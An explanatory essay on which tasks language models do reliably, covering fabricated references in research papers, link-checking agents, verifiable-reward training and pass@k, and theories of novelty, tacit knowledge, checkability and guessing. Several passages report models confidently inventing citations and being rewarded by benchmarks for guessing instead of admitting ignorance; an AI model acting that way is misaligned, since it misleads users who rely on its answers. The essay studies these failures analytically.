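# Shallow and deep work: which tasks language models do reliably

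## What "shallow" and "deep" work mean

Work is *shallow* if it succeeds whenever its output has the right form, or if it applies known patterns to material someone has already supplied. Examples are correcting a program's syntax and laying out a table. Work is *deep* if its value depends on a judgement that must hold outside the text, such as choosing one experiment over another. A *judgement* here is a decision about what is true, important or good enough when no given rule settles it. Many people who use language models expect them to do shallow work reliably and deep work unreliably.

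### A reference list

A scientific paper's reference list takes both shallow and deep work. Putting the entries into a journal's style, with the year in brackets and the title in italics, is shallow because it takes only the style guide and the entries. Making sure that each work exists and supports the sentence that cites it is deep. The list is useful only if both conditions hold, and a perfectly formatted entry can fail to meet either one.

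Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is a survey with about 800 links to technical research on making AI safe. A reader commented that its entry on AE Studio, a company that does some of this research, listed three titles that did not exist, including "Self-Correction in Thought-Attractors: A Nudge Towards Alignment". The links were correct, but each led to a real piece of work with a different name. According to the reader, the entry also listed a critique of the company's approach that did not exist and had a placeholder instead of a web address. The reader, who spoke of "our work" and supplied the real titles, called the false ones "plausible-sounding composites" and suspected that a language model had produced them and that the review process had missed them.

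*Methodology*, a page already published on the survey's website, describes how the researchers used models. They built simple pipelines that crawled the web for links, extracted metadata, filtered and sorted the results, and later did the final formatting. They wrote that they gave the models one simple task at a time and watched the results closely. They also tried to have a model rebuild their classification of the field from the papers up, found the results poor, and went through the filtered links by hand. When another reader asked how much AI had helped with the writing, they answered that they had written the review entirely themselves. Metadata extraction and formatting can each change a title without changing its link. It is not known whether that happened here, so this remains the commenter's suspicion.

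Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how often language models made up references in research papers. (An "LLM" is a large language model, and a "hallucination" is a plausible but false output.) They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched scholarly databases for every title. Some titles fail to match for other reasons, such as a garbled file or an obscure source, so the team took the failure rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimated an excess of 146,932 references for 2025. By August of that year, the excess made up 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, which hosts biology preprints, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in law and the social sciences. Most of the affected papers contained a few such references among many sound ones.

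Expert readers often miss fabricated citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 of them in 53 papers accepted for 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Fabricated references were still becoming more common in early 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* which found that one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

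All of these numbers measure the errors that authors and reviewers let through. Estimates of how often the models themselves make errors vary widely. In the experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they suggested. The range is this wide mostly because the rate depends on the model and on the information available to it.

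Language models can give far fewer dead links when they have a simple tool to check them. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses that ten systems from 2024 and 2025 gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and absent from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The researchers then wrote an 83-line checking tool that three models could use while answering questions. Broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. The tool could not classify up to a fifth of the links, but a closer look at 600 of those found that most were fine. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also used the tool but kept proposing links it had just flagged, and 7.5% of the model's final links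 were dead.

That tool would have passed the three false titles in the safety survey because their links worked. A title search like the one Zhao's team ran would probably have caught them. Neither method would detect that a real paper, listed with the right title and a working link, has nothing to do with the sentence citing it.

There is no easy way yet to check for that last failure. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, separates whether a claim is true from whether the cited source supports it, and describes automatically checking support at scale as an unsolved problem. The survey cites a 2023 audit in which sources fully supported only about half of the sentences written by AI search engines. It also cites PaperQA2, a 2024 system that matched human experts at synthesizing scientific literature, so models can do this work at least sometimes.

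### Models, agents and benchmarks

Models acquire their abilities in stages. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes the first stage, *pretraining*, in which the model predicts a hidden token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The training software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. It repeats this over a vast body of text from the web.

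The resulting model has learned a great deal but is hard to talk to. According to *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), the public had no interest in GPT-3, a 2020 model, until OpenAI trained it further and released it as ChatGPT. Such training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or, in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, from an automatic check, such as a program that compares an answer with the known result or runs code against tests. Developers relied heavily on this method in 2025. At the end of that year, *AI in 2025* (2025), the editorial that accompanied Arb Research's survey, described it as still unclear whether the gains carry over to tasks without such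 a check.

An *agent* is a language model that acts in steps, using tools and reading the results before it goes on. The models with the link checker were agents, and so are the "deep research" products that search the web at length and write a report with citations. Their design does not guarantee the depth that the name suggests. In the tests by Rao and colleagues, two such products together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran a simpler search. Nearly all of that gap came from Google's product, which invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%.

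A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. BLiMP, for instance, contains pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Benchmarks suit *checkable tasks*, where an easy and trustworthy test can tell right answers from wrong ones. Testing whether a link works is very easy, but the result is trustworthy only on that question. Some researchers also report a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

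*Reliability* is how often a system gets the same kind of task right over repeated attempts, which can be very different from how well it does on its best attempt. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and every time with probability *p*^*k*. At *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 5, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once and a 33% chance of succeeding every time. The first figure matters to someone who can recognise the one good answer among five, while someone who has to use whatever comes out cares about the second, or about *p* itself.

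Here, a judgement has *external validity* if it holds in the world it is about. The false titles fitted the list well but had no external validity. The term usually describes studies and tests, as in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), which warns that benchmarks seldom resemble the open-ended, interactive conditions in which people use AI.

### Other meanings in circulation

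The best-known use of "deep work" comes from Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, and describes work done by people. In his 2012 blog post *Knowledge Workers are Bad at Working*, he called tasks shallow if almost anyone could do them with minimal training, such as replying to e-mail or planning logistics. Deep work was demanding activity that draws on a person's training to produce rare and valuable results. His 2016 book put more emphasis on state of mind. It defined deep work as professional activities done in "distraction-free concentration that push your cognitive capabilities to their limit", as quoted in the review *Deep Work by Cal Newport*.

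Newport kept to this sense in *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?* (2026). He cited data on 164,000 workers from ActivTrak, a company that makes software for tracking what employees do on their computers. After workers took up AI tools, they spent 9% less time in focused, uninterrupted work, while the figure for other workers hardly changed. This finding is about human attention and doesn't show whether the AI's output was any good. A model has no attention to protect, so Newport's distinction can't be used to sort its tasks. Even a person's work can be deep in one sense and not the other. A buyer who glances up from her phone and rightly turns down a bad supplier has done nothing deep by Newport's definition, but the whole value of her decision lies in a judgement about the world.

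In 2025, the blogger Taylor Lunt used "deep" for thinking that finds new insights and "shallow" for thinking that uses insights someone already has. This distinction is also independent of external validity, since a new insight can be false and a case may require exactly the insight someone already has.

Mahowald and colleagues make a distinction closer to the one between shallow and deep work. They call knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities *formal linguistic competence*, and the ability to use language in real-world situations *functional linguistic competence*. They base this distinction on neuroscience. The brain areas that respond when people read, listen or speak do not respond when the same people do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or work out what a computer program does. Some people who have lost nearly all their language to a stroke can still play chess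 and solve arithmetic problems.

On the formal side, they found models close to human level, at least in English. A model that only counted pairs of neighbouring words would get "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table" wrong, because the noun next to the verb is singular. Current models handle such sentences well. One model trained on about as much language as a child might hear scored 86% on BLiMP, against 89% for people. Results were patchy on the functional side, which for them includes reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and social understanding. In one example that shows both sides, models recognised the correct form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but had trouble inferring that if the syntax is better, the semantics is too.

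They were writing about the generation of GPT-4, and their findings on mathematical reasoning no longer describe the strongest models, but the distinction between shallow and deep work has held up better. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) compares people and models on a few language and reasoning tasks and broadly supports the distinction, though models seem to process even grammar differently from people. *Large language models have learned to use language* takes a more generous view of the models. Its author objects to critics who judge them by how well they fit one theory of grammar, and points out that a five-year-old can speak perfectly well without being able to say what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

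But formal competence covers only part of shallow work. Mahowald and colleagues class understanding a computer program as reasoning, and therefore as functional competence, yet fixing a missing bracket in a program is very shallow work.

The version of the distinction based on external validity has no single author. Its closest relative in the literature is a philosophical question about what language models do. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) sets out two accounts. A model that names a country's capital succeeds on the first account if its answer fits the way the world is, and on the second if its answer fits the statistics of what people write. The two standards agree for most questions, so they are easy to confuse. They can differ when the facts change before the writing does. For example, "Warsaw" could remain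 the most likely answer to a question about Poland's capital after the capital had moved.

Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* describes an experiment that gives similar evidence. Researchers asked leading models to rate the reliability of news headlines and explain their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to people's, but people appealed to outside facts and earlier events, while the models' explanations followed patterns in language, such as which words tend to occur together. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's explanation is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the rating. A rating that agrees with people's also isn't necessarily correct.

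People also use "shallow" to judge how models work inside. Millière (2026), in a survey of the philosophy of language models, describes a long-running dispute between those who credit the models with humanlike capacities and those who attribute their success to "shallow pattern matching". This dispute does not settle which tasks models do reliably, because a system could in principle do deep work by shallow means, or fail at shallow work while using sophisticated ones.

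### Three properties that "deep" runs together

People who call a task deep may mean that it is difficult (few skilled people can do it, or they need a long time), that there is no easy way to check the result, or that success depends on facts outside the text. Only the last is in the definition of deep work, but deep tasks tend to have the other two properties as well. Predictions about what models will do badly vary considerably depending on which meaning is used. The table sorts nine tasks by all three properties.

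| Task | Difficult for a skilled person? | Cheap, trustworthy check? | Depends on facts outside the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a syntax error in a program | No | Yes: the program parses | No |
| Putting a reference list into a journal's style | No | Yes: the style rules | No |
| Summarising a memo that the user has supplied | No | No: someone has to compare the two | No |
| Confirming that a cited work exists | No | Mostly: a search of the indexes | Yes |
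| Judging whether a cited work supports a claim | Somewhat | No: someone has to read it | Yes |
| Finding the gap in a long informal argument | Yes | No | No |
| Writing a machine-checked proof of a hard theorem | Yes | Yes: the proof checker | No |
| Speeding up a company's database on its own machines | Yes | Yes: time it | Yes |
| Choosing which experiment to run next | Yes | No | Yes |

Every combination of the three appears somewhere in the table, so none of them can substitute for another. The answers also depend on which tools and texts the model has. A model without web access has to produce a reference from what it learned in training, and whether the work exists is then a question about the outside world. With a search engine and a checking tool, the model can look the reference up. If the user pastes the cited paper into the conversation, the model can judge whether it supports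 the claim by comparing the two texts, without needing any outside fact. There is still no quick way to check that judgment, because somebody has to read both texts.

Speeding up the database is the reverse. The work is hard and depends on facts about particular machines that may not be written down anywhere, but timing the database shows within minutes whether a change helped. An agent with access to the machines can try something, measure it and try again, so it doesn't have to be right the first time.

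The choice of an experiment can't be checked this way. The result comes after the money has been spent, and it shows only how the chosen experiment turned out, not whether one of the rejected experiments would have taught more. Forecasts are a little easier to grade, because almost anybody can check one, though only after its date has passed.

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof succeeds exactly if it has the right form, so strictly by the definition it is shallow work, even though finding it can be as hard as any intellectual work people do. This sounds absurd only if "shallow" is taken to mean "easy". Anyone who expects models to fail at deep work because it is hard should expect them to fail at finding such proofs too, but that doesn't follow if the trouble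 is missing checks or facts the text does not contain.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the conjecture, and someone had to judge the conjecture worth the effort. The checker can't help with either, because it will accept any valid proof, even if nobody needed the statement or a translation error made it trivial.

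## Theories of where the limit should lie

A machine-checked proof can be very hard to find and still count as shallow work, so difficulty alone doesn't explain where language models should fail. Four more specific theories put the limit at ideas nobody has had yet, knowledge nobody has written down, tasks with no automatic check, and questions where the right response is to admit ignorance. Each of these limits is close enough to the border between shallow and deep work to be mistaken for it, but none matches it exactly.

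### New ideas need search

Taylor Lunt defines deep thinking as thinking that finds new insights, and argued that the architecture of language models leaves them nearly incapable of it. The argument starts from how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, *n*. Computer scientists call a problem polynomial if this number grows as a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². For other problems, the best known methods take exponentially many steps, such as 2^*n*. When *n* is 50, *n*² is 2,500 and 2^*n* is about a million billion. Lunt holds that most problems worth solving, such as curing cancer or writing good laws, are exponential.

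On this account, people cope by collecting insights that rule out most of the options. There are at least 10^120 possible games of chess, but Lunt puts the number without obvious blunders closer to 10^40, and generations of players have narrowed it further. Finding such insights takes far more computation than using them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying human games, trained by playing millions of games against itself. Lunt estimates that playing a single game afterwards took 10 to 100 billion times less computation than the training. A language model in use is like AlphaGo Zero playing that single game, because its parameters no longer change and it applies the patterns stored in them. To find new insights, it would have to run the way AlphaGo Zero trained, which Lunt very roughly guessed would take at least a million times the computing power of GPT-4.5,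 a large model from early 2025.

The premise about exponential problems proves less than it seems to. Complexity theory describes how the computation needed for a problem's hardest cases grows as the cases get larger without limit. Curing cancer is not an endless family of cases, so it has no complexity in this sense. Where the theory does apply, the hardest cases may seldom come up. Airlines schedule their crews by computer every day, although nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the general problem. The same limits also apply to human brains. Lunt accepts this, and describes human progress as a partly blind search that many people carry out in parallel over centuries. Exponential growth therefore can't be what separates people from models, and the argument has to rest on the fixed parameters.

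The comparison with AlphaGo Zero weakens Lunt's argument, because the program also searched during play. Before each move, it examined many possible continuations with its parameters fixed. Silver and colleagues, who built it at DeepMind, reported in 2017 that the full program reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. The network without the lookahead reached 3,055. A player that far behind would almost never win a game. Lunt is right that learning took much more computation than playing, but a system that has stopped learning can still perform much better with search.

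Language models can search in several ways. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI quoted by Willison (2025), described how models trained against automatic checks learn to split a problem into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between approaches. A user can also sample many answers and keep the best. Google's AlphaEvolve does this on a large scale. Language models propose programs, an automatic score ranks them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Lunt grants that a model with enough room to write could in theory teach itself chess by writing out games and noting the lessons, though at absurd expense. The limit would then be one of expense, and what is affordable changes from year to year.

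One part of the argument still holds, which is that search helps only if something can tell good candidates from bad ones. A game of Go ends with a winner, but it may take decades to tell whether a law is good, and nobody can quickly rerun an economy a million times to see what happens. Lunt also makes the point about economies, and it suggests that the limit depends more on how easily results can be checked than on how novel the task is.

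Lunt's theory predicts that models will do well where existing insights suffice and stop making progress where new ones are needed, even on tasks with a perfect check. This is hard to test because, as Lunt admits, nobody can see from outside whether a solution needed a new insight. Lunt proposed testing models on newly invented games and later ran an experiment with some. Models have since proved long-open conjectures, which seems to count against the theory, though a defender can always say that the proofs recombine known techniques. In *AI in 2025*, Gavin Leech said much the same of that year's AI-assisted mathematics, and added that it is probably true of most mathematics. If he is right, people can do a great deal of valuable work without the kind of insight that Lunt thinks models lack.

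### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026), a sociologist of science and a computer scientist, place the limit at what has been written down. Their argument depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people use without having put it into words. They describe the early days of a type of gas laser, when scientists who worked from circuit diagrams naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire from the capacitor to the electrode too long, and the laser failed. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, so they could get a working laser without understanding why it worked. The explanation appeared in the literature only later.

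Collins and Thorne think scientists learn to judge each other's work in a similar way. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One of them called it professionally done, but they chose not to follow it up because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the same few people kept citing one another, and the paper read like a typical attack on relativity from a period that had passed. Collins and Thorne class nearly all of these reasons as tacit, and say that physicists acquire them through years of talk within small closed groups. Models learn from text and take no part in that talk. On their view, models therefore seem to grow cleverer mainly because people keep writing more down.

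But several of the physicists' reasons rest on written evidence. A model with a search engine can look up a journal, an author's record and a pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne allow that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text alone, but they object that a filter based on what is common in writing would exclude every radical idea from the start. The physicists' own filter has a milder form of this weakness, and one of them volunteered that he knew he risked missing an unknown Einstein.

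Collins and Thorne's experiment uses the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host then opens a different box, which he knows contains a goat, and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In late April 2025 the researchers told 20 models that survivors of an apocalypse were playing this game, and asked whether the contestant should switch. All 20 said yes, while all ten people whose answers the researchers used raised the possibility that a goat was now worth more than a car.

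The contrast is striking, but it is weak evidence for the theory. The researchers received 14 human replies and dropped four, including a "yes" and a "no" given without a reason. The models' answer is also correct if the contestant still wants the car. More importantly, people don't need to belong to a closed group to know that goats give milk and cars need petrol, and there is plenty of text about both. The models had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it. Collins and Thorne themselves offer a better explanation, which they call *overshadowing*. A familiar puzzle dominates the training text so heavily that the model gives the usual answer even when the details have changed. In another of their examples, someone puts a dead cat into a box, and GPT-4o gives it a 50% chance of being alive. This is a failure at shallow work, because the question contained everything the model needed.

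In 2023 ChatGPT still advised switching when the boxes had glass doors, but it later learned to answer correctly. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to online discussion of the example or to corrections by developers. Collins then made up a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way in. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, a result that is awkward for their account and that they call a puzzle.

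Collins and Thorne expected models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two of publication, because people would by then have written about it. This makes the theory hard to refute with published problems, since it can explain both a failure and a later success. Problems that the testers keep secret would be a fairer test. The theory clearly predicts that models should do worst in the newest areas of a field, where experts are still talking things over. It makes an exception for what Collins and Thorne call hypernormal sciences, such as molecular biology, where agreement on methods is so complete that research consists of solving set puzzles. They see no reason why machines could not contribute there.

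### What people can check, they can train

In 2025 two AI researchers proposed that the limit depends on whether answers can be checked. One of them, Jason Wei, proposed in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task's answers are to verify, the easier it is to train AI on that task. He listed five conditions that help: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the answer's quality, and the check can rank answers rather than only pass or fail them. A sudoku takes a while to solve but moments to check. A new diet is easy to suggest, but finding out whether it helps would take years. People can also make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or tests in advance.

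In *Verifiability*, Karpathy contrasts older software, which automated whatever a programmer could specify in rules, with neural networks, which can learn whatever they can practise. To practise a task, a network must be able to restart it, attempt it many times and receive an automatic reward for each attempt. Other abilities have to come from imitating people or generalising from practice on checkable tasks.

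The arithmetic of training shows why the check matters so much. In a common form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which researchers abbreviate to RLVR, the model writes a group of attempts at each problem. The check gives attempt *i* a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 or 0, and the software computes the attempt's *advantage*:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

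where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The software then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from exactly the problems it most needs to learn.

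The reward also covers only what the check measures. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, complained that models' code often works but is bloated, brittle and full of copied passages, and suggested that training probably includes no good reward for style. Someone has to decide what to test, and that decision is deep work. The blogger Alperen Keles doubts that two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system. A program can pass every test even if the wrong tests were chosen.

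Wei supports his law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have so far solved them. He also notes that a benchmark without an easy check would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens the evidence, because if almost all benchmarks are easy to check, we can learn little from them about how models do on other tasks.

Karpathy revised his version in the 2026 talk, where he attributed the unevenness of models to checkability combined with what the laboratories care about. Models improved sharply at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, he said, because OpenAI had added a lot of chess to the training data. The revision is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because when a model fails at a checkable task, anyone can say the laboratories weren't interested in it. He also thought that people could make almost anything checkable to some extent, for instance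 by having a panel of models judge writing. Such a panel easily meets most of Wei's conditions, but it may not meet the condition that its verdicts match the real quality of the writing.

How well models do deep work that can't be checked depends on how much carries over from training on checkable tasks, a question Leech left open in December 2025. He thought training had brought more tasks within the range of what models had practised without making them generalise very far. He also reported how unevenly several OpenAI models scored across a set of separately measured abilities. The standard deviation was 0.50 for GPT-3, 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for o3. It was also 0.83 for o1, the company's first reasoning model. Most of the increase therefore came before verifiable rewards became a major part of training, so checkability can't be its only cause. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human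 Supervision*, a survey from August 2026, cited a finding that reasoning learned from verifiable rewards helps much less with general question answering than with checkable problems.

### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

Researchers also disagree about what verifiable rewards achieve on the checkable tasks themselves. The dispute turns on *pass@k*, the usual name for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If a model has produced *n* answers and *c* of them are right, the usual estimate for any *k* up to *n* is

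pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers drawn from the *n* are all wrong. With 10 answers, 2 of them right, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Researchers then average over all the problems in a benchmark.

Training can raise this average for small *k* and lower it for large *k*. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B, and that a model's chance of solving each is the same on every attempt:

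| | Chance on A | Chance on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@14 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 51% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model does far better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B, and the untrained model does better when both get 14 or more attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual problems. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before reinforcement learning (*base models*) and after it. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems with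 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the team found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that a base model had answered correctly. They concluded that the training makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce and adds no fundamentally new ones. Learning from a stronger model's written reasoning, known as *distillation*, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

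Several replies from 2026 show that this conclusion was too strong. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. These gains did not show in the average because even more problems became unsolvable over the same period, so both sides were partly right.

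Cai and colleagues also raised the average. They used repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model a few worked solutions from a teacher, and then resumed the usual training. Their method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. But the teacher supplied what the model lacked, and Yue's team had already found that a teacher can add abilities a model lacks.

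There is also a theoretical argument for a ceiling. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof that methods of this family make no progress if the base model can't produce any correct answer. Taken literally, this excludes very little, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. In practice, though, nobody can sample long enough to find a solution that turns up once in a trillion attempts. According to the survey's summary, the training makes a model more consistent where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour close to the edge of its competence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests this could happen because a model that has become dependable at simple steps can chain them into solutions it never reached before.

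Whether this kind of training adds ability or draws out existing ability matters less for reliability than the dispute suggests. Leech called the view that it only makes existing abilities easier to use "deflationary", and remarked that the view would not mean much even if it were true. A higher pass@1 is most useful on tasks where it is hard to pick the right answer out of many, but those are also the tasks where this training is hardest to carry out.

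### Ranking research by how people evaluate it

In 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked how much AI safety work could be left to AI, and ranked kinds of research by how easy they are to evaluate. The easiest is what he called "number go up" research, which aims to improve a single score. Next comes normal science, in which experiments and mathematics constrain the answer, but people still have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what it means. He ranked conceptual research, such as philosophy and speculation about the far future, as the hardest to evaluate, because people can only think and argue about it, and no later result settles the question. As evidence, he pointed out that experts in the sciences often reach agreement and philosophers seldom do.

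The ranking is based on the available tests, not the kind of thinking involved. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because people could test it through its predictions and mathematics.

One reader replied that normal science contains more untestable judgement than this allows. The reader had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating either experiment would only confirm its figure. The reader thought that one of the experiments had measured something else, and that somebody had to notice the hidden assumption. Carlsmith answered that once anyone proposes such an explanation, further experiments can probably test it. The reader's best point was that when a model reviews a paper, a person can usually check a particular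 flaw it finds, but has no comparable way to confirm a finding that nothing is missing.

Carlsmith's ranking measures how hard it is to know whether work is good, and models may do good work that nobody can grade. He did not conclude that they must be bad at conceptual research. He thought the best models already did philosophy better than most bright undergraduates, and he noted that such work needn't wait for experiments.

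*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives a more detailed version. Besides how easily results can be checked, it considers how well someone has specified the task, how quickly feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task combines. Africa expected models to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in AI safety within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. He expected no such change within 18 months in turning a vague worry into a precise question or in deciding which questions matter. He described the numerical evidence on turning worries into questions as thin, and allowed that models might be able to reach research taste through reasoning and search.

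### Scoring rules that reward guessing

The remaining theory explains why a model that lacks an answer often gives one anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that false statements begin in pretraining, even if the training text contains no errors. Some facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, for example, so a model can learn it only from the training text, and one mention may not be enough. The paper derives a minimum error rate from this. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

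A model could say that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it will average 64 points and 36 errors, compared with 60 points and no errors if it admits ignorance. Developers who choose models by these scores will therefore favor models that guess.

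Kalai's team proposed stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains on average by answering only if

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

At a threshold of 75%, each error loses three points, so the guessing model's average score falls to −44 while the honest model's stays at 60.

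This theory fits the made-up references well, since a good guesser would produce plausible titles. It also predicts that the problem will shrink when a model can look the answer up, as it did when Rao and colleagues gave models a link checker. The theory is less useful for judgements. Its remedy is to deduct points for errors, but someone has to be able to identify the errors, so it needs the same answer key that checkable training needs. The remedy may still help with deep work if training a model to admit ignorance about birthdays also makes it more candid about experiments, but that again depends on training carrying over to tasks without a check.

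### What each theory predicts

The table applies the four theories to the same five tasks. Most of these tasks do not appear in the original sources, so the entries are inferences from each theory's premises. A model that formats references well and chooses experiments badly would fit all four theories about equally. Proofs and obscure facts distinguish the theories better. The novelty and checkability theories give different predictions for a proof that needs a new idea, and only the guessing theory directly explains a confident error about an obscure birthday.

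| Task | Novelty | Tacit knowledge | Checkability | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a reference list into a journal's style | Reliable: known patterns are enough | Reliable: the rules are in writing | Reliable: a program can check it | Reliable: there is nothing to guess |
| Writing a machine-checked proof of a hard theorem | Fails if the proof needs a new insight | Depends on whether the methods are in print | Improves quickly | Little harm: the checker rejects bad guesses |
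| Giving an obscure person's birthday from memory | No special difficulty | Poor if little has been written about the person | Improves, because an answer key can exist | Confident errors |
| Judging whether a paper from the edge of a field deserves attention | Good if known standards are enough | Poor: the standards pass between experts in talk | Lags behind checkable tasks | A verdict that sounds too certain |
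| Choosing which experiment to run next | Poor if the choice needs a new insight | Poor in a young field, better in a settled one | Lags behind checkable tasks | A firm choice that hides real doubt |

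## Controlled tests with altered and newly made problems

A model may solve a published problem because the solution was in its training data. To rule this out, researchers change a known problem's names, numbers or wording but keep the method needed to solve it, or they invent a new problem. Accuracy should fall if the model relies on surface form and stay about the same if it has learned the method. The researchers also know the new answer, so a program can mark thousands of attempts.

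Accuracy can also fall because the new version is harder or ambiguous, because the model refuses it or reaches its output limit before finishing its answer, or because the answer key is wrong. All of these have happened, and some of the best-known results look weaker now that other researchers have checked them.

### Three influential results

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 problems from a popular benchmark of school arithmetic into templates, filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Accuracy usually fell, more with new numbers than with new names, although the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Adding a clause that made no difference to the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and showing a model eight worked versions of the same question generally didn't restore it. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58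 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The researchers suspected that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

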